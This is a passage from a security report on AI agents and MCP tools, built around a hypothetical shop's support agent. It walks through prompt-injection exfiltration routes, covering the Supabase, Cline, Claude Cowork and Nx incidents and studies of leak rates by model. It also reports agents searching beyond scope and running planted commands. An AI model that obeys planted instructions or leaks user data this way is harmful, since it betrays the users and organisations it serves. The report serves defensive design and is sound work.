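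Tools that directly modify something outside the model rose from 27 per cent of tool usage to 65 per cent between November 2024 and February 2026. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites these figures from Stein's count of 177,436 tools on public MCP servers.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on the trifecta and widens it to cover changes. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

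- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering anything outside the model, such as a record or a booking. An agent that needs all three properties in one session shouldn't operate autonomously. At a minimum it needs supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable check.

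Meta illustrates the rule with a bot that manages someone's e-mail. A spam message steers the bot into forwarding the contents of the inbox to the attacker. The developer can block this attack in three ways. The bot could read messages only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work without any sensitive data, which removes B. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C.

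The shop's agent has all three properties, and each is hard to give up. It can't accept messages only from trusted senders, because its customers are strangers. It needs private data to tell customers where their parcels are. The remaining option is to give up C, so that the agent could no longer change the database or act on websites, and would only draft replies for a person to send. Checking 400 drafts a day at one minute each would take someone nearly seven hours.

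Meta also allows an agent to switch configuration partway through a session. It might browse the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This suits a research task, where the user can read the result on the screen. The shop's agent has to send a reply after it reads a ticket and looks up an order, so this switch wouldn't work for it.

The rule is also rather coarse. If the narrow look-up tool described earlier were the agent's only source of private data, an attacker would have very little to steal. But under a strict reading of the rule, the agent would still have three properties, because it would read outside text, access private data and send messages.

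In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, even though an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state can do harm without any private data. An agent that could only read tickets and reply to them could still send false refund instructions to hundreds of customers. Part of the disagreement depends on what counts as a "sensitive system". If the shop's order database counts, an agent that can wipe it also has property B and the rule covers it, but the rule doesn't cover harmful changes to systems that nobody thought to classify as sensitive.

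Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design can satisfy it and still fail, for instance when a user blindly confirms a warning. For the shop, the rule is most useful as a quick first test. The full list of routes is still needed for any agent that fails the test or passes it with A and C.

### A census of real tools

How often real tools have these capabilities, and how often an attack through them works, are separate matters. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, studied both. They collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools from two public directories and a community list, and looked for three capabilities:

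- fetching text from outside sources that an attacker might control
- reading sensitive local data or a user's personal data
- sending arbitrary text to an outside destination.

A language model first proposed each tool's capabilities from its description and parameters. Three reviewers then checked the proposals and settled disagreements by majority vote, which left 5,666 potentially risky tools. The researchers then had an agent in the code editor Cursor call these tools, with fake secrets planted where practical, and checked the logs to see what each tool did. They confirmed the risky capabilities of 1,062 tools (8.7 per cent of all tools) on 370 servers (27.2 per cent of all servers).

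Some of the other 4,604 tools may also be dangerous. About 30 per cent of the servers needed accounts that the researchers had trouble getting, sometimes because a service required a credit card. Other servers depended on software that was impractical to set up at this scale, and several didn't run reliably. The 8.7 per cent figure counts only the tools that the researchers could show working, so the true share is probably higher.

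The overlap between capabilities was tiny:

| Confirmed capability | Tools |
|---|---|
| Fetches outside text only | 472 |
| Reads private data only | 391 |
| Sends data out only | 180 |
| Two of the three | 17 |
| All three | 2 |

A reviewer who examined these 12,230 tools one at a time would have found only 2 that provide a complete theft route on their own. One of the two runs any command on the user's computer, so it can fetch a page, read a file and upload it. For nearly all the others, the danger appears only when someone combines tools.

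The researchers would probably have found more tools with two capabilities if they had followed Willison's reasoning. They classed the popular `fetch` tool as one that only brings in text, but by his reasoning a tool that can open any web address can also send data out in the address.

### Ten tool chains in practice

Zhao and colleagues tested whether attacks through such combinations work by building ten chains out of widely used tools. They paired tools from different servers at random for nine chains and took all three tools from one server for the last. They ran each chain ten times. In each run, a user made an ordinary request that led the agent to read a web page or e-mail containing planted instructions. They counted the run as a success if private data reached the intended recipient.

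| Planted text arrives in | Private data comes from | Data leaves through | Leaks in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Local file | Gmail | 8 |
| Web page | Settings of a desktop-control program | Notion | 7 |
| Web page | Excel file | Feishu document | 6 |
| Web page | Slack messages | E-mail campaign | 4 |
| E-mail | Record of recent tool calls | New issue in a project | 3 |
| E-mail | Other e-mails | E-mail, all on one server | 3 |
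| Web page | Environment settings | Slack | 2 |
| Web page | Linear projects | Monday.com | 2 |
| Web page | SQL database | Linear | 1 |
| Web page | Monday.com board | Name of a folder in a music collection | 0 |

The paper emphasises that nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but a chain needed only one leak in ten runs to qualify. The 100 runs produced 36 leaks in total, which is a better measure of how often an attack worked. Ten runs are too few to give a precise rate for any one chain. Even the chain that never leaked could have a true leak rate of about 26 per cent, since a chain with that rate would go ten runs without a leak about one time in twenty.

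The researchers suggest that attacks work better when the tools have related functions. One chain required the agent to read a web page, look up a work plan and put it in the name of a record collection. That is an odd sequence of tasks, and the attack failed every time. The explanation is plausible, but ten chains are too few to establish it. If it is right, the shop is at greater risk, because its agent routinely looks things up and puts them in replies. However, the chain with a SQL tool, which most resembles the shop's worst theft route, leaked only once.

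The researchers also configured Cursor to run tool calls automatically, so nobody could refuse one. The experiment therefore tested what happens after an organisation stops requiring approval. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 20 per cent of new users, and over 40 per cent of experienced ones, let their agent run everything without asking.

### Differences between models

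For the ten chains, the researchers let Cursor choose the model. In a separate test they kept one chain, from web page to local file to Gmail, and varied the model, the application and the style of the planted text. There were three styles and five applications, with five runs of each combination, again with automatic execution. Added up over all the combinations, the results for the six named models were:

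| Model | Leaks | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 75 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now a year or more old, resisted every attempt, which is the study's strongest evidence that a better model helps. But 75 failed attempts in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 4 per cent. The planted text also came in three fixed styles, and an attacker who kept adjusting it to the model might succeed more often. The later GPT-5.1 did far worse in Goel's test, which used a different setup.

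Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model behaves similarly in different applications, but GPT-4.1 is an exception in their data. It leaked in 9 of 15 runs in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and in only 3 of 60 in the other four applications, so the program around a model can evidently matter a good deal.

The models in this study are from 2025 or earlier, so its success rates are an outdated guide to the best models of late 2026. The deletion test by Yao and colleagues shows that cheaper models still differ enormously. New models affect the census less because it covers what tools can do, whichever model calls them. A file reader and an e-mail tool form the same route with a new model, even if that model follows planted instructions less often.

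Zhao and colleagues also outline two attacks that don't begin with theft and need only outside text and one powerful tool. In one, a message in a chat channel gets the agent to run a command that gives the attacker access to the computer. In the other, the agent adds a command to a file that the computer runs whenever the user opens a new command-line session, so the attack continues after the agent has stopped.

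### Why vendors' counts disagree

Security companies have published their own counts, and the results differ widely. PolicyLayer's *The State of MCP Security* (2026) covers 517,973 tools on 32,820 servers and finds that 43 per cent of the servers have at least one tool that destroys data or runs commands. Rapid7 examined MCP servers it could run and found that arbitrary code execution was the least common capability. It rated most of the servers as low risk individually but gave no percentages. PolicyLayer sells a gateway that checks tool calls, so it benefits if customers find the numbers alarming. Rapid7 also sells security products, but it wrote its post to reassure readers.

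Both findings can be true, because they measure different things. PolicyLayer's figure combines servers that can destroy data (28.1 per cent) with servers that can run commands (26.2 per cent), and some servers can do both. Its second group includes any SQL tool without a read-only restriction, such as `run_sql`. Rapid7 put database queries in a separate category and singled out arbitrary code execution as the severe case. A tool that deletes customer records therefore puts its server in PolicyLayer's 43 per cent but does not affect Rapid7's finding.

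The 43 per cent figure also counts servers rather than individual tools, so a server with 50 harmless tools and one that deletes things counts in full. In PolicyLayer's largest source of servers, only 5.8 per cent of the individual tools were destructive, and almost 72 per cent of all servers had no destructive tool.

Results from two other vendors show how much a count can depend on definitions. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) found 12,520 MCP services that anyone could reach over the internet and classified 687 of them under system control, which includes running commands. *MCP Poses Security Risks* describes a study by Pynt that produced both a high and a low figure from the same servers.

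| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *MCP Poses Security Risks*, on Pynt | Servers with at least one sensitive capability | 72% |
| PolicyLayer | Servers with a tool that destroys data or runs commands | 43% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Servers with a tool confirmed as useful for data theft | 27.2% |
| *MCP Poses Security Risks*, on Pynt | Servers rated high-risk | 9% |
| Censys | Internet-reachable services that offer system control | 5.5% |

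PolicyLayer also introduces some error by classifying tools mainly by the verb in their names, and it has verified only 0.3 per cent of the results. Its list of tools that move money through the payment company Stripe includes one called `high_refund_ratio`, which sounds more like a statistic. Searches of this kind can also miss dangerous tools. Yao and colleagues listed every tool in 40 code repositories and found that their own rule-based search had missed 83 per cent of the destructive ones. Their definition of "destructive" was broader than PolicyLayer's and included sending messages, so the same error rate may not apply. Still, the shop has good reason to inspect each tool instead of searching its list for words like "delete".

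PolicyLayer also estimates that an agent connected to five servers has a 94 per cent chance of having at least one tool that destroys data or runs commands. The calculation starts from the chance that a server has no such tool, which is 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. The chance that five servers all lack one is 0.57 multiplied by itself five times:

1 − 0.57^5 = 1 − 0.06 = 0.94

This calculation treats the servers as independent, as if each were picked at random, but people choose servers for a purpose. A researcher may connect five search services that can't delete anything, while an engineer may connect five cloud services that all can. If each person's servers were all alike in this respect, the chance would stay at 43 per cent however many they added. PolicyLayer acknowledges the assumption and expects the true figure to be slightly lower. It could be much lower, depending on how similar each person's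 servers are, and the report has no data on that.

Even an accurate figure would describe only the tools, because none of these counts records whether the agent also reads a stranger's text.

### What MCP's annotations can and can't do

Since March 2025, an MCP server has been able to label each tool's behaviour with four standard true-or-false annotations. An application might be able to use these labels to build the shop's list automatically.

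| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite something, and not only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with people or systems outside a closed domain | True |

The defaults are deliberately cautious, so an application should treat a tool without annotations as one that might delete things and might interact with the outside world. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, an application can use annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation. For example, it might run a trusted read-only tool immediately but show a warning before running a destructive one.

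Each annotation has "hint" in its name because it may be wrong. The maker of a malicious server could mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files, and an honest maker could make a mistake. During the original discussion, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how an application could use information that it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the specification requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page of documentation for programmers, goes further and says that applications should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

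Even honest annotations would miss some of the shop's routes. The tools' makers would correctly mark `search_files` as read-only, because it changes nothing, and `reply_to_ticket` as non-destructive, because it adds a message without deleting anything. An application that asked for approval only before destructive calls would then let an attacker take any of 40,000 files without approval. `openWorldHint` would suggest that replies go to outsiders, but no annotation records that a tool reads private data. The maintainers similarly say that whether a tool called `search_emails` is safe depends on the agent's other tools.

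Many makers don't add annotations to their tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally run servers at random from the official registry and got 195 to start. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8 per cent had no annotations. Makers seem to decide for a whole server at a time, since 72 servers had annotations on every tool and 122 had none on any. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, only 41.5 per cent of tools had no annotations, so a reviewer who looked only at popular servers would overestimate how common annotations are.

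Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, studied 98,291 tools on remote servers and found a much lower share with no annotations, 26 per cent. That share rises to 47.2 per cent without one publisher, which supplied 45 per cent of the tools and filled in all four annotation fields on every one. Makers had marked only 3.1 per cent of all the tools as destructive.

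Missing annotations would matter less if applications followed the cautious defaults, but many don't. Yao and colleagues read the source code of 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits to see how they handle an ordinary tool call. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference. Most of those 39 never asked for approval, and the rest asked regardless of the annotation. Of the two exceptions, the command-line version of Codex uses annotations to decide whether to ask, and the other leaves the decision to a language model. In one version of the deletion test, where a destructive annotation was the server's only protection, all 180 planted deletions that the models attempted succeeded.

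The Model Context Protocol's maintainers don't claim that annotations can do more, and they recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out. Annotations from the shop's own servers could still help the shop keep its list of tools current, if someone checks them against the code.

By July 2026, a group within the project was considering six proposals that would add the missing columns, according to Model Context Protocol. GitHub and OpenAI jointly wrote one on trust and sensitivity after running into gaps in their own use of MCP. The group is also discussing whether to annotate a tool's results as well as the tool itself. An application could then mark a session as tainted as soon as the agent reads a customer's ticket, and apply stricter rules to every later call.

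## Limiting file search and shell commands

The shop's `search_files` tool can't change anything or send anything out, but it can reach 40,000 files when the job needs only 200. Because it can find files as well as open them, an attacker who steers the agent doesn't need to know what the shop keeps on that machine.

### Why search is more dangerous than opening a named file

If the agent can only open files by name, the hostile customer who wants the shop's payroll has to guess the folder and the exact file name, and most guesses will return an error. With a search tool, he only has to describe what he wants, and the agent will refine its search terms based on the results, just as it would for an employee.

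In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted malicious instructions for AI code editors. One instruction asked for any login details for Amazon's cloud service on the computer. Three of the five combinations of editor and model searched for them. In one of these, the editor Cursor started with the entire disk and then, without the attacker's involvement, narrowed the search to the users' home directories. It then listed the contents of the folder where these details are usually stored.

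An agent can leak files this way without running any code. In a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer, a user asked Claude's desktop application to download and review a tax document. Text planted in the document steered the agent to search the user's files and send what it found to the attacker inside a web address. The user saw no new permission request because they had already approved both tools for the download.

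Agents also search too widely when nobody is attacking them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, a user wanted a file from the current project and the agent searched the whole home directory. The researchers found prompt injection in only 21 of the reports, while in 130 the model did something the user hadn't wanted. Those figures probably understate attacks, since people can't report a theft they never noticed. Limits on file access seem worth having even if they only reduce accidents.

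### What a user's account exposes

Coding agents run with the privileges of the developer who starts them, as John Cranney of the security training company Secure Code Warrior explained in Fortune (2025). This ambient authority usually gives them access to several kinds of secrets.

| What the account holds | Where it usually is | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| SSH keys, which log in to other computers without a password | A hidden folder in the home directory | Log in to the company's servers |
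| Access tokens for services such as GitHub | Settings files of command-line tools | Copy private code or publish software in the owner's name |
| Configuration files | Project folders | Use the database passwords and service keys in them |
| Environment variables, which are named values that a program passes on to every program it starts | The running program's memory | Use any keys among them |
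| Command history | A file in the home directory | Use passwords that someone once typed into a command |

An attack in August 2025 showed how much sensitive data real accounts contain. Attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software with about six million installations a week, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The malicious versions stayed there for about four hours. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the Nx team's own report, describes a script that ran on installation, scanned the computer for sensitive data, tried to use any AI tools it found, and uploaded the results to a public project on GitHub.

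According to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), the script used command-line agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon to search files, with their permission checks turned off. This worked in hundreds of cases, although the models' safeguards sometimes intervened. Wiz found more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens, dozens of working cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 other files among the stolen data. Someone then used the stolen tokens to make over 5,500 private projects public, affecting more than 400 users and organisations.

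Some victims hadn't chosen to install Nx. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an Nx extension for a popular code editor installed the newest version of Nx just to check the version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the malware.

The malware was already running on the victim's computer, and it started the AI tool and gave it a task as if it were the user. This was not indirect prompt injection, because no agent came across planted text while doing something else. The attackers also got in through an ordinary implementation bug. An automated check at Nx pasted the title of each proposed code change into a shell command, so a title could contain its own command, much as the order number could in the shop's faulty form.

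The Nx attackers didn't really need the AI tools either. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* (2025) argues that it would have been more reliable to write the search as normal code and test it beforehand. An attacker who can only plant text in a ticket can't run a program on the shop's machine, so the agent's ability to search is much more useful to him than it was to them.

### Why a shell covers every capability

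If the shop added a shell to its list, it would have to answer yes to the questions about outside text, private data, sending data out and making changes, because a shell runs any command. A single call could read a private file, upload it and delete the original, so a shell has all three parts of the lethal trifecta without any other tool.

The shop's agent has no shell. If it had one, it would have five tools that read private data and three that send data out, so the number of theft routes would rise from 8 to 5 × 3 = 15. It would also have four tools that can change something, bringing the total number of routes from 11 to 19.

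An agent with a shell can also bypass limits on its other tools. The program that runs the agent can refuse file tool calls for paths outside the project, but a shell command goes to the operating system, which checks only the account's permissions. Zhong and colleagues count 77 reports in which rules for the file tools failed to cover the shell.

Reading a command before it runs gives only limited protection. A build command looks harmless, but it also runs code from every outside package the project uses, and one of those packages could copy an SSH key. Lists of "safe" commands have failed repeatedly for much the same reason, since they are based on a command's text rather than what it does.

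### How often coding editors ran planted commands

Liu and colleagues wrote 314 instructions based on a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and planted them in rule files, which tell a coding agent how to format and organise code. Developers often download these files from strangers. The researchers then asked two editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, to tidy up a project according to the rules, and checked which commands ran.

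When Cursor chose the model, between 67 and 84 per cent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. The lowest success rate in the study was 41 per cent, for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro. More than 70 per cent of the attacks succeeded in Cursor with the same model, so the program around the model made a large difference here too. In Cursor, instructions to explore the computer worked 91 per cent of the time, instructions to obtain passwords and keys 68 per cent, and instructions to send data out 56 per cent.

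An attack counted as a success if the editor ran a command that matched the attack's purpose, even if the command didn't finish. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, the editor had carried out the whole action in about 90 per cent of the successes.

Several features of the test pushed these high rates up. A rule file is meant to instruct the agent, so the model had more reason to obey it than to obey a customer's complaint. The editors also ran every command without asking for approval. Requiring approval might not have stopped all the attacks, though, since in most of a further 314 tests Cursor put the harmful command into the project's own code, which a developer might run later. The versions tested date from mid-2025, and the researchers ran each test only once.

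The wording of the planted text strongly affected the results. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, the usual wording worked 15 times, one weaker version worked once, and another never worked. The developer's request hardly mattered, as at least 15 of the 20 attacks succeeded with each of five different requests. Phrasing the task carefully therefore gives a developer little protection against an attacker who can keep rewriting the planted text until it works.

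### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its makers added a separate AI agent to their GitHub project to sort incoming issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the issue's title went directly into the input of the agent, which could run shell commands.

Its makers had limited what the agent's job could do on GitHub. It could read the project's code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code. However, the job shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time, with another job that published a new version of Cline every night. The security researcher Adnan Khan described the resulting route in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026):

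1. An attacker opens an issue with planted text in its title.
2. The text steers the agent to run the attacker's program in its shell.
3. The program replaces files in the shared cache.
4. The nightly job loads those files and runs them, which gives the attacker the tokens that Cline uses to publish software.

Khan tried the planted text in his own copy of the project, and the agent ran the command every time. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, which had been released a few weeks before Cline deployed it.

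He reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and got no useful answer. When he published it on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within half an hour. But while replacing its tokens, Cline deleted the wrong one, as its *Post-mortem* (2026) admits. On 17 February someone used the token that was still exposed to publish an unauthorised version, which stayed available for about eight hours and installed another open-source program on users' computers. That program was harmless, but the same access could have been used to deliver malware.

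Nobody has established that the intruder came in through the issue-sorting agent, though Khan calls this the most obvious path. The route did exist, and it involved both an agent with far too much power and a badly separated cache.

Cline fairly compares the arrangement to giving every GitHub user a shell. The permissions its makers had checked were quite narrow, but the shell gave access to something they didn't cover. A reviewer could easily have prevented this part of the problem, because sorting issues doesn't require a shell. Cline now says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access.

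### Goel's experiment with four defences

Goel also measured how much safer simple limits made his GPT-5.1 agent. The agent had tools to read files, write files, run shell commands, make web requests and run a pipeline (a prepared series of automated steps). He set up four scenarios, each with its own defence, and ran each scenario ten times without the defence and ten times with it, for 80 runs in total. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for instance by using a powerful tool it didn't need, reading secrets or sending them out.

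| Scenario | Defence | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Task completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the shell when it only needs to read and write files | A shorter list of allowed tools | 40% | 0% | 70%, 60% |
| Files in the project contain planted instructions | A filter on the content | 90% | 50% | 100%, 100% |
| Commands can read secrets in environment variables | Removing the secrets | 100% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
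| A pipeline script sends out secrets | A check of the script against a policy | 100% | 0% | 100%, 100% |

Secrets leaked in every unsafe run of the last three scenarios. In the first scenario, the agent used more power than it needed but leaked nothing.

The filter was also the slowest defence. It added 3,219 seconds, or nearly 54 minutes, because the agent kept retrying when it couldn't access the filtered text. Removing the secrets added 23 seconds, and the shorter tool list added 36. The policy check saved 208 seconds because the agent spent less time trying things out.

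Two of the zeros were almost guaranteed, because an agent can't misuse a shell that isn't on its list and a command can't read a secret that has been removed. This makes the result less surprising as a finding about GPT-5.1, but it is also why such limits are preferable, since they would work just as well with a model that followed every planted instruction. The content filter, by contrast, had to recognise an attack, and Goel attributes its poor result to the difficulty of telling planted instructions from legitimate text that the task requires.

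With only ten runs per phase, it isn't certain that the filter helped. If it had made no difference, a gap as large as the one between nine unsafe runs and five would turn up about one time in seven. The fall from four unsafe runs to none could also be due to chance, though the explanation above makes that unlikely. The falls from ten to none almost certainly weren't due to chance.

There are other reasons not to apply the percentages elsewhere. Goel tested one model in four artificial scenarios, and he matched each defence to a problem he had also designed. Nobody adapted the attacks to get around the defences. He says the rates illustrate only his setup, and notes that production agents may have legitimate uses for the access he removed.

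### Five ways to limit file and shell access

The choices below can be combined, and most of them are weak alone.

| Limit | What it stops | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A folder limit on the file tool | That tool reading anything outside one folder | Someone has to keep the right files in the folder | The agent can't find files it needs, or the system's log shows it reading from other folders |
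| A copy of only the needed files | Access to everything else, and damage to the originals | Copies go out of date, and someone has to transfer any changes back | Outdated answers, or a private file that someone copied by mistake |
| A cleaned environment | Commands picking up keys from environment variables | Programs that need a login fail until they get a narrower one | Login errors, or a key in use from an unfamiliar place |
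| A sandbox | Any program the agent starts from going beyond permitted files and networks | Some legitimate commands fail | Frequent requests to run a command outside it, until someone turns it off |
| No network | Direct uploads and downloads | No web pages, online services or new software packages | Failed connections, or no sign at all if data leaves through another tool |

A folder limit is the easiest of these measures to set up and may be enough for an agent that has only a file tool. If the agent also has a shell, the operating system has to enforce the limit, because the file tool's rules don't apply to shell commands. Cleaning the environment leaves a similar gap because it removes keys from environment variables but not from files.

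A copy gives better protection on a separate machine or in a sandbox that can't see the originals, because an agent with a shell can read both if the copy is in another folder on the same computer. A copy also limits the damage from an accidental deletion, which matters because 40 per cent of the incidents with a known outcome in Zhong and colleagues' collection were partly or wholly unrecoverable.

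A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit which files and networks a program can reach. It is the strongest of the file limits because it restricts what a command can do, however the command is written, but it works only while it is on. Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, one had no sandbox and three had one that was off by default. The other two, Codex and Cursor, used a sandbox by default but offered to rerun failed commands outside it. Sandboxes had blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors, and repeated offers to rerun commands led some users to turn the sandbox off altogether.

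The same researchers tried to build a restriction that users would leave on. Their Linux file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, and prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the user could still review the harmful changes before accepting them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had to respond to fewer requests. This is promising for accidents, but a user can't undo the leak of a key that has already reached an attacker.

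### The Claude Cowork leak

Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a general-purpose agent for office work, had several of these limits when it came out in January 2026. It could read only folders that the user connected, and it ran commands in a virtual machine that blocked access to almost all of the internet. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could still get files out.

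In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a document from the internet that supposedly helped with analysing such files but contained hidden text. When the user asked for the analysis, the hidden text steered the agent to upload the largest file it could find to the attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on its list of permitted sites. The file contained financial details and parts of social security numbers, and the agent did not need a person's approval at any point.

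Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, notes that the list was there to protect users from this kind of theft. But it controlled only which company received the data, not whose account it went to, and anyone can open an account with Anthropic. An organisation that permits a large file-sharing or e-mail service has the same problem.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for the main demonstration. In a separate test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records through the same vulnerability. Researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in Anthropic's chat product, and the company had acknowledged it but not fixed it. Apostol (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine after the demonstration.

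The limits did reduce the damage. The attack took a file from the connected folder, but nothing in the demonstration escaped the virtual machine to reach the rest of the computer. The limits don't protect confidential files inside the connected folder, so connecting a folder with only the files needed for the task would have exposed much less.

### From 40,000 files to 200 in the shop

To answer tickets, the shop's agent needs 200 files, such as product manuals, delivery rules and the returns policy. The shop could copy these to a separate machine that holds nothing else and run the agent there, under an account with no stored keys. `search_files` then couldn't reach the other 39,800 files, however the attacker worded the ticket. The copy should be read-only, since the agent doesn't need to edit these files to answer tickets.

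A folder limit inside `search_files` would be quicker to set up than a separate machine, but a steered agent might get around it with `control_browser`, because a web browser can usually open files on its own computer. If the agent stayed on the old machine, the limit would have to cover both programs. With a separate machine, the shop doesn't have to think of every program that can open a file.

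The choice of the 200 files matters more than their number. A payroll spreadsheet among them would be as easy to steal as before, and easier to find. A useful test is whether the shop would mind seeing the file on its public website. Manuals and delivery rules pass this test, but internal notes on when to grant an exceptional refund don't. If the agent needs those notes, the shop should assume that a determined customer will eventually read them.

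If all 200 files pass, `search_files` is no longer a source of private data. The three remaining sources and two ways to send data out give 3 × 2 = 6 theft routes instead of 8, which lowers the total from 11 to 9. Because the copy leaves out customers' saved attachments, `search_files` also no longer brings in outside text, provided that employees wrote or checked everything in the copy. If a customer attaches a photo of a broken kettle, a separate tool could show the agent only the attachments to the current ticket.

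Most of the ongoing work is keeping the copy up to date. When the returns policy changes, someone has to update the copy, or the agent will keep quoting the old policy. The shop can log searches that return nothing and review them weekly to see which files are missing. It should not reconnect the old folder to fill those gaps. It should also not give the agent a shell for a small job such as converting photos, because a tool that only converts photos would do.

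After these changes, an attacker who steers the agent can still get all 200 files, other customers' tickets, anything in the five logged-in accounts and, through `run_sql`, the records of all 50,000 customers.

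## Limiting arbitrary SQL

The shop's `run_sql` tool adds no limits of its own, so an agent steered by malicious input can do anything the tool's database account is allowed to do. That account can read and change all 30 tables.

### What a tool that runs any query gives away

An attacker can exploit this access without knowing anything about the shop's database. Databases store a description of their tables and columns, called the schema, and a steered agent can query it like any other data. MCP servers for databases often include tools for this. *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) describes the common set as one tool that runs queries, one that lists the tables and one that describes them.

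With the schema, the agent can write queries that combine tables. For example, it could match customers to their orders and refunds and return a list of who bought what and where they live.

The database account an agent uses may give it access to more than the tables. According to *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, an agent should never connect as a superuser, the most powerful kind of account in the database program PostgreSQL. A superuser can read stored login credentials and end other people's sessions.

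A superuser can even have Postgres start a program on the database's machine. AWS (2026) fixed a flaw in its Postgres MCP server that let an attacker reach this feature through planted text, even in read-only mode, if the account had the right to use it. With such an account, `run_sql` would in effect give an attacker a shell on that machine. The shop judged that this tool could "probably not" send data out, so it should check the account's rights first.

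### The Supabase demonstration

In July 2025 the AI security company General Analysis showed what an attacker could do with such a tool. The demonstration used the MCP server from Supabase, a service that hosts Postgres databases for app developers. The server lets a coding agent work on a developer's database. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* quotes the main parts of the demonstration, and Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* adds which database account each person used.

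The app in the demonstration was a support system that relied on row-level security. Ordinary database permissions mostly cover whole tables, so an account that can read the ticket table can read everyone's tickets. Row-level security adds a rule that the database checks for each row, such as requiring the row's customer number to match that of the customer making the query. Two customers can then run the same query, and each gets only their own tickets.

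| Who | Database account | What the account allows |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | `anon` | Creating their own tickets and messages |
| Support employee | A limited support account | Reading and answering tickets, but no access to sensitive tables |
| Developer's coding agent | `service_role` | Any query on any table, with no row-level rules |

Supabase exempts `service_role` from row-level security on purpose, and warns developers never to expose its key to customers. In the demonstration, customers never saw the key, but their messages reached an agent that used it:

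1. The attacker files a ticket through the public support form. Its text contains instructions aimed at a coding agent.
2. A developer asks the agent in Cursor to show the latest tickets, which is an ordinary request.
3. The agent loads the schema and reads the new ticket, so the planted text enters the model's input.
4. The steered agent reads every row of `integration_tokens`, a private table of access tokens.
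5. It adds the tokens to the ticket as a new message.
6. The attacker reloads the ticket page and reads them.

Row-level security would have blocked the customer's account at step 4, and ordinary permissions would have blocked the support employee's account. The agent's account had permission to run both queries, so the database ran them. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, with a coding agent in place of Hardy's compiler.

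Willison points out that most attacks of this kind need several MCP servers, but Supabase's supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta alone. The outbound channel is easy to miss because the agent never contacted anyone outside and only wrote to a table that the attacker could read. The shop should check whether its agent can write to anything that customers can read. If its website shows customers a delivery note from the orders table, for example, a steered agent could use `run_sql` to copy other people's data into the note on the attacker's order.

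### Supabase's reply

General Analysis staged the attack, and no real customer lost data in it. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) states that no leak through MCP had been reported at any of the company's customers. A victim might not notice a theft like this, because it leaves only valid queries in the logs, but nobody has presented evidence that one has happened.

Supabase also disputed that MCP bypasses row-level security. The database did enforce its rules on every account they covered, but Supabase acknowledged that the demonstration used an account they didn't cover. A developer who has written a rule for every table may still be surprised that none of them applies to the agent.

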